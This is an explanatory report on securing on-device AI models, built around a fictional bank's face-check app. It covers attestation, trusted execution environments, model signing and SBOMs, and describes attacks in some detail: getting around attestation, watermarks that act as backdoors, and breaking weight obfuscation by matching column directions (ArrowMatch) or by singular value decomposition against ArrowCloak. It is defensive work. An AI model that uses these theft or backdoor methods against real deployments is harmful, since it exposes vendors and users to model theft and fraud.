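In tests on five models, loading took 449 milliseconds longer on average, and each later run took at most 16 milliseconds longer. The survey by Huang and colleagues reports that MMGuard could automatically protect 37 of 43 apps (86%), but Hua and colleagues' own paper reports 37 of 58 (64%). Most failures involved model formats or operations that MMGuard did not support.

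Someone who controls the phone can get around both protections. The app has to add the secret numbers back, so the original weights appear in memory. The hash check runs in the app's own code, which the phone's owner can change.

The check is more useful against an outsider who can replace a file on a customer's phone but cannot alter the app. The flaw in EngageLab's SDK might have given an attacker that kind of access to a downloaded model. If the vendor supplied a poisoned model, MMGuard would protect that model.

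### Proving theft with a watermark

A watermark is a hidden mark that helps an owner prove a model is theirs, but it does not prevent theft. The owner has to find an app that seems to contain the stolen model, test it, and persuade a court or an app store to act.

In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues propose that app stores add the marks, since many developers lack the skill. The mark is a small pattern that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. To create it, the tool runs pictures containing the pattern through the model and swaps the score of the right answer with that of the chosen wrong one. It then calculates new weights for the last layer:

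W′ = X⁺(Y′ − b)

X holds the numbers that enter the last layer for these pictures, Y′ holds the swapped scores, and b is a constant the layer adds. The tool solves for the weights without any training by using X⁺, the pseudo-inverse of X, which exists even when X has no ordinary inverse.

The researchers tested three network designs on four sets of pictures. In every case, the pattern produced the chosen answer more than 80% of the time. They count a suspect model as stolen if this happens at least 40% of the time, a threshold they chose by comparing 100 marked models with 100 clean ones. Marking a model also makes it less accurate, especially if the app store has little suitable data. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the store had plenty, but the loss could reach the 12.8 points mentioned earlier if it had none, which would be far too much for a face check.

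Such a watermark is also a backdoor. In a skin cancer app, the researchers made the pattern change "melanoma" to "dermatofibroma", a harmless growth. Anyone who learned the pattern could cause the same mistake on purpose. The app store would keep a database of the patterns for all the models it had marked, and anyone who stole the database would have a backdoor into each of them. The bank should not accept this risk in a model that approves payments.

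A thief may also be able to remove the mark by retraining the marked model. The mark survived three attacks that made a new copy of a model, but the researchers did not test retraining because LiteRT models do not normally allow it. However, the conversion of LiteRT models described earlier provides the gradients that retraining needs.

### How attestation works

So far, the bank's server has no way to tell whether a request comes from the real app on an intact phone. Attestation gives it some evidence. Google offers this through Play Integrity. In the bank's case, it could work like this:

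1. The customer enters a payment, and the app calculates a hash of the details.
2. The app sends the hash to Google Play and asks for a verdict.
3. Google examines evidence about the app and the phone, then returns an encrypted verdict that includes the hash.
4. The app sends the payment and the encrypted verdict to the bank's server.
5. The server has Google decrypt the verdict. It checks that the verdict is recent, names the bank's app and contains the hash of this payment.
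6. The server looks at Google's findings on the app and the phone and decides whether to accept the payment.

Google reports whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed. It also grades the phone at up to three levels. The middle level generally requires a Google-certified version of Android. The highest requires proof from the phone's security hardware and, on recent versions of Android, a security update from the past year.

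Apple's App Attest identifies a particular installation of an app:

1. The bank's server sends the app a random number that it will use only once.
2. The app asks the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, to create a pair of keys. The private key never leaves it.
3. Apple certifies that the matching public key belongs to the bank's app on a genuine Apple device. The certificate also covers the random number.
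4. The server checks the certificate and saves the public key.
5. For each important request, the app signs the details with the private key. The server checks the signature, and also checks that a counter has gone up since the last request, so that nobody can send an old request again.

In both systems, the bank's server has to make the decision. If the app checked the result itself, a fraudster could alter the app to ignore it.

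Attestation works best against altered copies of the app and programs that impersonate it. It cannot confirm that a picture came from the camera or that a model is free of backdoors. If the bank built a malicious SDK into its own app, the app would still pass because it is genuine.

### How attackers get around attestation

People have extracted attestation keys from genuine Android devices and used them to make modified phones appear intact. Google can revoke a key once it knows about the leak, but until then the false attestations look valid. A fraudster can also use an intact phone to obtain genuine verdicts for a program that runs elsewhere. Tying each verdict to one payment makes this harder, unless the fraudster can make the real app request a verdict for a payment they choose.

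Hardware attestation mainly describes the system that the phone booted, so some attacks do not change the evidence it provides. The Pixel 9 exploit took over the kernel after a normal boot, and a phone attacked that way might well still have passed attestation. App Attest does not reliably detect a compromised operating system either.

The bank should therefore treat a good result as one piece of evidence and still watch for unusual payments. A bad result is only weak evidence of fraud, because an honest customer with an unusual phone can get one too.

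### Customers with other operating systems

Some people replace their phone's Android with another version, often for privacy or to keep getting security updates. GrapheneOS, for example, is designed to be harder to attack. It keeps the bootloader locked and checks its own software at start-up, but Google has not certified it, so it does not reach Play Integrity's middle level. If a bank's app requires that level, GrapheneOS users cannot use it. A phone with certified Android can reach that level even if it has not had a security update for years.

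Such a rule can therefore exclude a well-protected phone and admit a vulnerable one. It also gives Google considerable influence over which operating systems people can use for everyday services.

The bank can avoid much of this harm. Android also has a form of hardware attestation that does not depend on Google's certification of the operating system. The bank's server can use it to recognise GrapheneOS by the key that signs the system, though the bank must then decide which systems to trust and keep that list up to date. When a phone fails the check, the bank could also ask for a second proof of identity or lower the payment limit, and leave the rest of the app working.

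### Why research favours the model's owner

As mentioned in the first section, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found an imbalance between research on attacks and on defences. They say their review covers 71 papers, but their selection table lists 61, of which 17 present attacks and 44 present defences.

| Threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
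| Loss of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or blocking the service | 1 | 0 |

By this count, 61% of the defence papers concern theft, more than the half given in the review's abstract.

The zero for adversarial examples partly reflects how the researchers searched. They searched for defences using terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "privacy-preserving", but not "adversarial training" or "robustness", and looked only for work on phones and other small devices. Defences such as adversarial training do exist. In their survey, Huang and colleagues also credit obfuscation with hindering these attacks, since an attacker who cannot read a model has more trouble calculating which pixels to change. But obfuscation only makes the misleading pictures harder to produce, and an obfuscated model shown one still makes the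 same mistake as the original.

Financial incentives may explain some of the imbalance. A company whose model is stolen bears the loss itself, so it has a reason to pay for protection. But when someone fools a spam filter or an image filter, most of the harm falls on the people who relied on it.

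## Can protected hardware keep a model safe on a compromised device?

If a whole model stays inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) while it runs, someone with root access to Android can use the model but cannot copy it. Software protections cannot prevent this copying, but few app developers can run a whole model in a TEE today. Less demanding designs leave part of the computation to ordinary chips, and many of them rely on obfuscation that attackers have repeatedly broken.

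### How a TEE works on a phone

A phone with a TEE runs a second, much smaller operating system beside Android. It runs a few security programs, called trusted apps, which handle things like fingerprint data and encryption keys. The hardware stops Android, and everything that runs on it, from reading the TEE's memory. The Pixel 9 exploit gave control of Android's kernel, but that alone would not give an attacker access to the TEE.

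Most Android phones use Arm TrustZone to provide a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to *TZ-LLM*, TrustZone gives the processor a secure state and a non-secure state, and Android runs in the non-secure one. To call a trusted app, Android uses a special instruction that hands control to a monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the chip, which switches the processor to the secure state. One hardware controller keeps non-secure programs out of up to eight protected regions of memory. Another stops them from sending commands to devices that the TEE has reserved.

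If the fictional bank could put its face model in TrustZone, a payment might work like this:

1. When the phone starts, secure boot checks the maker's signature on the TEE's operating system.
2. The customer confirms a payment, and the bank's ordinary app calls the bank's trusted app.
3. The TEE's operating system decrypts the model's key, using another key that the hardware makes available only to the TEE.
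4. It gives the model's key to the bank's trusted app and to no other program.
5. The trusted app decrypts the model in protected memory, runs it and returns the answer.

Someone with root could copy the encrypted model file from storage and read the answer, but they would not get the weights.

Android also has protected virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the system that hosts it can normally read its memory. On phones that support protected virtual machines, a small program called a hypervisor runs beneath Android and stops Android from reading the virtual machine's memory, even if an attacker controls Android's kernel.

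A virtual machine can use scattered pieces of memory, while TrustZone needs large unbroken blocks. But the hypervisor's memory protection adds a step whenever the processor looks up an address. *TZ-LLM* reports that this step slowed ordinary apps on a development board by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. The protection also does not control devices that access memory directly, so the hypervisor has to restrict those separately.

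Apple's equivalent, the Secure Enclave, runs only Apple's software. Apps can use it for keys, as in App Attest, but they cannot load a model into it. Apple uses it for Face ID, and on recent iPhones the main AI chip switches to a secure mode for that work. The bank could therefore use Face ID instead of shipping its own face model. But Face ID confirms only that the face matches one enrolled on the phone, so it cannot check the identity of someone opening an account.

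### Why language models are hard to fit inside

A quantised face model of about 10 megabytes needs little protected memory. The largest model tested in *TZ-LLM*, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, takes about 8 gigabytes, and according to the paper, ordinary smartphones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. TEEs usually reserve their memory when the phone starts, and permanently reserving 8 gigabytes would leave too little for other apps.

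The TEE could instead reserve memory only while the model is in use. But TrustZone requires unbroken blocks of memory, so Android may first have to move other apps' data, which took up to 4.2 seconds on the test board. The TEE must also start the runtime, load the model from storage and decrypt it. Together, these steps delayed the model's start by 11.6 seconds.

Speed is a bigger problem. Phones normally assign the neural processing unit (NPU) to Android, so a trusted app has to use the main processor. On the test board, the main processor needed 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The NPU was 12.5 times as fast, cutting the wait to about 13 seconds. But moving the NPU's driver into the TEE, along with the parts of Linux it depends on, would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code and many possible flaws to a system that is safer when small.

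### Running the whole model inside

*TZ-LLM* keeps the whole model inside TrustZone and reduces both delays. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can prepare later layers while the NPU runs earlier ones. After a reply, it keeps some of the first layers in protected memory if the phone has room, so the next reply can start sooner.

To share the NPU, the researchers left the large driver in Android, where it handles scheduling and power. They added a driver of about 1,000 lines to the TEE to start the protected jobs. Before each one, the small driver stops Android from sending commands to the NPU, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory. If it gave access sooner, an ordinary job still running could copy the weights.

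Across three sets of realistic prompts, this protection increased the wait for the first word by 5.2% to 28.3% and the time to generate the rest by 1.3% to 4.9%. If a reply would start after 13 seconds without protection and take another 30 seconds to write, then with protection it would start 0.7 to 3.7 seconds later and finish about 1 to 5 seconds later.

These percentages may understate the delay a user would notice, because the unprotected system in the comparison also reloads its model from storage for each request. A phone that always keeps its model in memory would start sooner. Compared with that kind of system, protection added 8.1% to 21.2% to the wait on two of the three sets of prompts. On the third, which had short chat messages, the researchers report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times. They ran the tests on an Orange Pi development board running OpenHarmony, so the times on a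 commercial phone could be quite different.

Another research system, *ASGARD*, puts the model in a protected virtual machine and gives that machine secure access to the phone's AI chip. It works on older Arm chips, and its developers report almost no slowdown.

### Splitting the model

A developer can also protect only part of a model and let the ordinary chips run the rest. Early designs put the first or last layers in the TEE. This often fails if the model was adapted from a public one, because a thief can download the public model, copy in the exposed layers and retrain the result with a little data.

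TEESlice, a design from earlier research, deals with this during training. The developer trains the model so that what it learns from private data ends up in separate parts, and only those parts have to run in the TEE. The drawback is that the developer must change the model and retrain it.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, choose the parts to protect in a finished model. They work with tensors, the blocks of weights that make up each layer, and give each tensor a score:

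score = contribution to training × (1 − similarity to the public model)

The contribution measures how much the tensor's changes during training reduced the model's errors. The similarity compares the weight that the private and public models give to each part of a picture. A tensor's score is its contribution multiplied by one minus its similarity. If one tensor has a contribution of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.95, it scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A second tensor with a contribution of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The second needs protection more, although it contributed less to training, because a thief could replace most of the first with its public counterpart.

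The developer then simulates a theft by copying the exposed tensors into a public model, training it on the private model's answers and measuring its accuracy. They protect enough tensors to keep that accuracy within, for example, one percentage point of what a thief could reach if the whole model were hidden.

Sun and colleagues report almost the same protection as hiding the whole model, at 5.85 times the speed on average. But they tested only one simulated thief, and a better attack might get more from the exposed tensors. Their system also disguises sensitive tensors and sends them to an ordinary chip outside the TEE when that is faster, so the model's safety then depends on the disguise.

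### Disguising weights for an outside chip

Disguises are attractive because running a model inside a TEE can be extremely slow if the TEE can't use a fast chip. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that language models took 112 times as long as normal to run entirely inside a TEE, compared with 1.49 times with its own disguise. The case for disguises is weaker when the TEE can use the NPU, as in *TZ-LLM*, because the model then runs much faster.

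Most of a language model's computation is multiplying inputs by weights. In the simplest way of disguising the weights, the TEE multiplies each column by a secret number and shuffles the columns. An ordinary chip then multiplies the inputs by the disguised weights, and the TEE reverses the scaling and shuffling in the result.

For example, if a column has two weights, (3, 4), and its secret number is 2, the outside chip receives (6, 8). For an input of (1, 2), the chip calculates 6 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 22. The TEE divides this by the secret number to get 11, the same result the original weights give (3 × 1 + 4 × 2).

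Think of each column as an arrow on a graph. The arrow to (6, 8) is twice as long as the arrow to (3, 4), but it points in exactly the same direction. A standard measure of how closely two arrows align is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Now suppose the bank adapted its model from a public one in which this column was (2.9, 4.1). The cosine between the public column and the disguised (6, 8) is 0.9996. An unrelated public column such as (4, −3) gives 0. The thief can therefore tell which public column the disguised one came from, even after the TEE has shuffled them.

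In August 2025, *Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, presented an attack called ArrowMatch that does this for whole models. It works because adapting a public model barely changes the direction of its columns. In their tests, the cosine between a private column and its public original was 0.9994 on average, compared with 0.20 for the next most similar public column. After matching the columns, the attack estimates their lengths from the public model and adjusts them with data amounting to less than 1% of the original training set.

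The ArrowMatch attack defeated all five disguises it was tested against. On one image task, a thief without access to the private weights could build a model that was 44% accurate, and a thief with the undisguised weights reached 93%. A thief using ArrowMatch on the disguised weights reached between 87% and 90%, depending on the disguise. The attack needs the public model that the private one was built from, so it would not work in this form on a model that a firm had trained from scratch.

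### ArrowCloak and the attacks that broke it

Wang and colleagues answered their own attack with a new disguise, ArrowCloak, which also turns the arrows. It replaces each column w with

w′ = p w + q v

where v is a secret mask that all the columns in a layer share, and p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. In the example, let v be (2, −2), p be 2 and q be 4. The column (3, 4) becomes (6, 8) + (8, −8) = (14, 0), and its cosine with the public column falls to 0.58.

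The TEE can still correct the result with little computation. For the input (1, 2), the outside chip returns 14. The TEE multiplies the input by the mask, which gives 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −2, and then multiplies this by q to get −8. Subtracting −8 from 14 gives 22, and dividing by p gives 11. The TEE needs to multiply by the mask only once for each layer and input, however many columns there are.

ArrowCloak reduced the average accuracy of models stolen with ArrowMatch from 87% to 60%. On a desktop computer with an Intel TEE, a language model with 1.5 billion weights took 23.3 seconds per input when it ran entirely inside the TEE, 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, and 4.3 seconds when the chip outside the TEE received undisguised weights. These times could differ on a phone.

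ArrowCloak lasted about a year before Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) by looking at all the columns together. ArrowCloak shifts every column in a layer along the same line, so that line stands out in the data. The attack finds the line with a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, and removes it from both the disguised and the public columns. A column of 768 numbers still has 767 other dimensions to compare, which is plenty for matching the disguised columns to the public ones.

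The attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns in all six test cases. It needed no training data or model queries, and took about 11.5 seconds on one small language model. Three recovered classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

The obvious fix is to shift the columns along many secret directions instead of one, which Liu and colleagues tried on the small language model. The last column of the table compares the amount of arithmetic needed to undo the disguise with the amount needed to run the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

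| Secret directions | Recovered model agrees with the original | TEE's work compared with using no outside chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the recovered model does no better than guessing between the task's two answers. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without an outside chip, so there is no reason to use the disguise.

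Wang and colleagues did not prove their claim that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. They only rewrote ArrowCloak's formula so that it looked like the hard problem, which does not rule out an easier way to break it.

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues broke ArrowCloak again, along with four other published methods of disguising model weights, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. The stolen models were about 90% to 91% accurate on average, compared with 91% for a thief who had the undisguised weights and 63% for one who had no weights. ArrowCloak regularly changes its secret numbers to limit what an attacker can learn about any one set. The attack exploits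 these changes by comparing at least four disguised versions of the same weights.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a disguise that mixes columns together. It cut the thief's average accuracy to 62%, with about the same overhead as ArrowCloak. But they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new disguise, and they do not claim it is secure in general. Since ArrowCloak looked just as good in its own tests, it would be unwise to rely on the new disguise yet. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues propose another scheme and judge the existing ones to be either slow or insecure.

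### What a TEE leaves open

Even a perfect TEE protects only what happens inside it. If the bank's trusted app gets its pictures from Android, a fraudster can still substitute a false camera feed. The fraudster can also query the model freely unless the trusted app limits attempts.

Android also carries the answer from the TEE to the bank, so an attacker could change a "no" to a "yes" on the way. The trusted app can prevent this by signing each answer and the payment details together with a key that never leaves the TEE. A TEE can also keep a language model's weights secret, but malware can still read the conversation from the screen.

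*TZ-LLM* also leaves side channels, because Android can see how much memory the model requests and how long each NPU job takes. The researchers expect this to reveal the model's structure at most, and know of no public case of anyone stealing a language model's weights from a device this way. Their design does not cover physical attacks. TrustZone does not itself encrypt memory, so someone with the right equipment may be able to read the weights from the memory chips.

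The trusted code can have its own flaws. A runtime inside the TEE may contain the same kinds of bugs that auditors found in ExecuTorch, and an attacker could exploit them with a malformed model file. *TZ-LLM* limits the damage by preventing the model's trusted app from accessing the memory of other trusted apps and of the TEE's operating system. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around this kind of isolation.

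An attacker can also get in before the TEE starts. A TEE depends on secure boot to load the right software, and Ledger's USB attack on MediaTek phones exploited a flaw in the start-up process. The storage keys it extracted would not be enough to decrypt a model with a separate key in the TEE, but an attacker who can change the software that starts the TEE might get that key as well. Fingerprints and other encryption keys could be exposed too, because phones often use the same TEE to protect them.

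### What developers can use today

| Protection | Who can use it | What it does for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in the phone's secure hardware | Any app developer | Protects signing keys, but the app still decrypts the model in ordinary memory |
| The phone's own face or fingerprint check | Any app developer | Can make a separate face model unnecessary |
| A trusted app in TrustZone | Phone and chip makers, and companies they approve | Can hold a small model |
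| A protected virtual machine | Mainly phone makers, for software they preinstall | Can hold a larger model if the phone has enough memory |
| *TZ-LLM*, *ASGARD*, *TensorShield* and ArrowCloak | Researchers | Prototypes; attackers have broken ArrowCloak |

The bank cannot include a trusted app in its Google Play download, because phones accept only trusted apps that the phone or chip maker has approved. A bank that negotiated approval with one manufacturer would still have to support customers with other phones. Android has also generally allowed only system software to create protected virtual machines.

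The maker of a doorbell camera is in a better position because it chooses the chip and signs the firmware. It can install its own trusted app if the chip supports TrustZone and has enough protected memory. A small model that recognises faces at the door could then run entirely inside TrustZone, so the maker wouldn't need to split or disguise any of its weights.

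## How can suppliers' code, models and devices be checked?

A trusted execution environment can keep a model secret, but it doesn't stop a backdoored model from running, so the fictional bank also needs to check what its suppliers give it. A digital signature can show who released a model or firmware image and whether it has changed since. It can't show that the contents are safe, because a model or image that was backdoored before signing will still have a valid signature.

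### What a signature on a model proves

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly that file.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign. The simplest is that the publisher released the file. The other two are a record of how it made the model and a claim about the model's properties, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, but the claim can still be false. The coalition advises users to decide in advance whose claims they trust, and to trust a publisher less if it makes a false claim.

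Signature checks work well against an outsider who tampers with a download, but they do little against a hostile face-check vendor, whose signature on a backdoored model would be genuine.

### From release to the phone

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. A model often consists of several files, and an attacker could leave the weights alone but change the settings file beside them. The format therefore uses one signature for the whole set. For the bank, it would work like this:

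1. The vendor finishes the model and calculates a hash of each file.
2. The vendor puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature is in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
3. The bank downloads everything and checks that the vendor signed the list.
4. The bank recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. If one differs, it rejects the model.
5. The bank checks again just before it loads the model, in case someone has swapped a file since the download.

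The third step fails if the bank accepts any valid signature, because an attacker can sign a model too. The bank has to specify which signer it expects. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models give the IBM email address that must have signed the model. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI.

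If a publisher's private key leaks, an attacker can sign malicious files with it. Publishers can avoid keeping a long-lived key by using Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in to an account and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign files, but the publisher can find the false signatures in the log.

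The OpenSSF tools are meant for developers' computers and model repositories. On a customer's phone, the app's signature covers any model inside the app, and the phone checks that signature during installation. If the app downloads a model later, the bank has to add its own check. The app could contain the bank's public key and use it to verify each new model's signature before the runtime opens the model. That would stop a hacked download server from supplying a false model. The phone's owner could still remove the check, as with MMGuard.

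### Where conversion breaks the chain

Google (2025) describes at least three stages in developing a typical AI app. One team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and the result then goes into an app. Each change to the weights, including quantisation, produces a new file with a new hash, so the earlier signature no longer matches.

| Step | Does the model file change? | Who can sign the result? |
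|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases the full-precision model | – | The vendor |
| The bank adapts it to its own pictures | Yes | The bank |
| The bank converts and quantises it | Yes | The bank |
| The bank builds the app | No | The bank, by signing the app |
| The phone prepares the model for its own chip | Yes | Nobody outside the phone |

The Coalition for Secure AI wants whoever changes a model to sign the new version. The bank's signature on the quantised file would not by itself show that the model came from the vendor. To preserve the link to the vendor, the bank can also sign a record of which file it started from and which converter it used. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the common formats for ingredient lists record a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic proof of it.

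The bank can test its own conversion by repeating it on a second computer. If the converter always gives the same output for the same input, the two files should have the same hash. A difference could mean that someone has tampered with one of the computers. But this test can't find a backdoor that quantisation activates, because both computers would produce the same backdoored model even if nobody had tampered with them.

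### Ingredient lists for software and AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with 17 partner organisations, calls for each entry to include the component's name, version, producer, hash and licence, and how it relates to other components. The list should also cover the components' own dependencies.

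Such a list is most useful when someone discloses a flaw. When the ExecuTorch loading flaws became public, a company with lists for all its apps could have searched those lists for the affected versions. Without them, it would have had to ask each development team or take the apps apart.

An ordinary list might omit the model, because CISA allows authors to leave out files that are not code. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of fields for AI systems, 13 of them for models. A shortened entry for the bank's face model, with invented details, might look like this:

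| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | FaceMatch Mobile 3.2 |
| Producers | The face-check vendor (training); the bank (quantisation) |
| Last changed | October 12, 2026 |
| SHA-256 hash | 9f2c…41ab |
| Made from | FaceMatch 3.2, full precision; the vendor withholds the name of the model it started from |
| Properties | Convolutional network; 10 million weights stored as 8-bit integers |
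| Input and output | Colour picture, 112 × 112 pixels; list of 128 numbers |
| Training | Supervised learning; sources of the pictures unknown |
| Known limits | Not tested on people under 16 |
| Licence | Commercial, for the bank's app only |

CISA asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The bank could press the vendor about the starting model, but perhaps nobody knows where all the pictures came from.

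Gaps like these are common. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, point out that many of the largest model developers treat their training data and models' ancestry as trade secrets. They also criticise the G7 list for calling its fields "minimum elements" without making them mandatory, so a buyer can't treat it as a baseline. They suggest that, as a first step, contracts and regulations should require companies to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. Buyers would have to trust those answers, because they would not see the list of what a product contains.

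Even a complete list doesn't describe how a model behaves. If the bank's face model had a backdoor, the entry above could be the same except for the hash. A signature shows only that nobody has altered the list since it was signed. To find missing components, someone has to compare the list with the software, for example with a tool that analyses compiled code.

In the Mastra attack, an accurate list would have included easy-day-js, but it would have helped developers only after Microsoft exposed the package, when they needed to know whether they had installed it. The G7 group warns that a list is not enough unless companies connect it to tools that look for known flaws.

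### Reviewing an SDK

The bank can pin its SDKs, so that its build tools accept only the exact versions and hashes it has approved. Pinning has to include the SDKs' dependencies, since the Mastra attack came in through a dependency. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release would also have protected developers from that attack. But waiting is harmful when the release fixes a flaw, as with EngageLab's SDK, so the bank needs a faster way to adopt security fixes.

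The bank should also give the app as few permissions as possible, because its SDKs share them. SparkCat needed access to the gallery, but the photo pickers in Android and iOS let a user give an app individual pictures without that access. On Android, an SDK can add its own permission requests and components to the merged manifest, so the bank should compare that file before and after adding an SDK. This comparison would have revealed the exposed component in EngageLab's SDK, though a reviewer would still have had to recognise the danger.

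Reviewers can then run the app on a test phone and record which servers it contacts, which files it opens and when it asks for permissions. SparkCat's request to GitLab might have looked odd in a food delivery app, but a tester who never opened the support chat would have missed its request for access to photos. An SDK that takes instructions from a server can also change its behaviour after the review, so the bank would have to repeat these tests after release.

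Google has retired the SDK Runtime, but Android still lets developers run part of an app in an isolated process with its own user ID and no permissions. The bank could put its AI runtime there, send it one face picture at a time and get the list of numbers back. An attacker who used a malformed model to take over the runtime could read those pictures but would not get direct access to the app's stored files or the internet. This suits code that only calculates, but many SDKs expect the app's full access and would not work there.

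### Checking phones and gadgets

Google certifies Android devices that pass its compatibility tests, and owners can check a device's status in the Play Store's settings. Google also scans manufacturers' system software for harmful preinstalled apps. Certification is a good reason to prefer one cheap tablet or TV box over another, but a scan can miss malware that Google hasn't seen.

Verified Boot checks the software each time the device starts and while it runs. The maker divides the system partition into small blocks, usually of 4 kilobytes, and calculates a hash of each. It groups these hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks too, and continues until only one hash is left, which it signs. A 4-gigabyte partition has 1,048,576 blocks. A block can hold 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the levels of hashes above them fill 8,192 blocks, then 64, then 1. The device can check any block by calculating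 only four hashes, so it can check each block when it reads it instead of checking the whole partition at start-up.

Verified Boot can also refuse old firmware, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw.

Buyers should also look for a promised update period. It shows how long the supplier will provide fixes, but not how quickly each one will arrive. Pixel 9 owners waited 193 days for the Dolby fix despite a promise of seven years of updates.

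Owners can put gadgets on a separate Wi-Fi network, such as the guest network that many routers offer. An attacker who controls a camera on that network should not be able to reach the family's laptops on the main one. A guest network would have made the Wi-Fi password in the Shark vacuums less useful to an attacker, but it would not have protected the vacuums' cameras, because the commands came through the maker's servers. Separating the networks may also prevent a phone on the main network from finding a speaker or printer on the other.

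### Which check would have caught Keenadu?

Most of these checks, including Verified Boot, would have failed against Keenadu, because the malware was in the tablets' firmware before the maker signed it. A promise of updates would not have helped either, since official updates also carried the malware. According to CyberInsider's *New Keenadu Android backdoor found pre installed in tablet firmware*, the backdoor was still in firmware released after the vendor had acknowledged a malware problem. Putting the tablet on a separate network might have protected other devices, but not the tablet itself.

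The best chance to catch the malicious file was before the build, when it was disguised as a MediaTek component. The tablet maker would have detected the extra file if it had accepted only files signed by MediaTek, or compared its folder of MediaTek components with a list of hashes from MediaTek. A software ingredient list generated from the folder alone would probably have listed the file under its false name. Someone who controlled the build computer could have switched off the comparison, so a second team or an outside laboratory should repeat it on the finished firmware.

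### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including phone apps. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists three deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the company learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. For a severe incident, it is due within one month.

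According to TechTarget, severe incidents include malicious code getting into a product. A developer who discovered SparkCat today in an app sold in the EU would therefore probably have to report it. The flaw in EngageLab's SDK would not have had to be reported as an exploited flaw, because nobody is known to have exploited it.

The duty to report also covers products that were already on sale and products that the maker no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But makers don't have to search their old products for problems, so a maker that doesn't look may have nothing to report.

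Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, fix flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years, and keep an SBOM. The SBOM needs to cover at least the top-level dependencies, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. An SBOM that met this minimum for an app built with Mastra could list Mastra but omit easy-day-js.

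These dates have not changed, but some of the supporting work is late. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving standards bodies two more months to finish the technical standards due in 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). Under the Commission's timeline, further standards are due on October 30, 2027, only six weeks before the law applies in full. The Commission also published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects authorities to consult it.

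### Other rules in the EU, UK and US

The EU's radio equipment rules set some security requirements for devices until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. Since August 1, 2025, they have required internet-connected wireless devices to avoid harming networks. Devices that handle personal data or payments must also protect the data and guard against fraud. The rules apply to phones and other devices but not to apps sold separately. CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* reports that a regulation issued in April 2026 will replace the rules on December 11, 2027.

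Since April 29, 2024, the UK's product security regime has banned default passwords that are shared or easy to guess on consumer connectable products. Makers must also explain how to report a flaw and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period, so a maker can comply by promising a very short one. It also exempts most tablets that can't connect to a mobile network, so Wi-Fi tablets like some of those infected with Keenadu could fall outside it.

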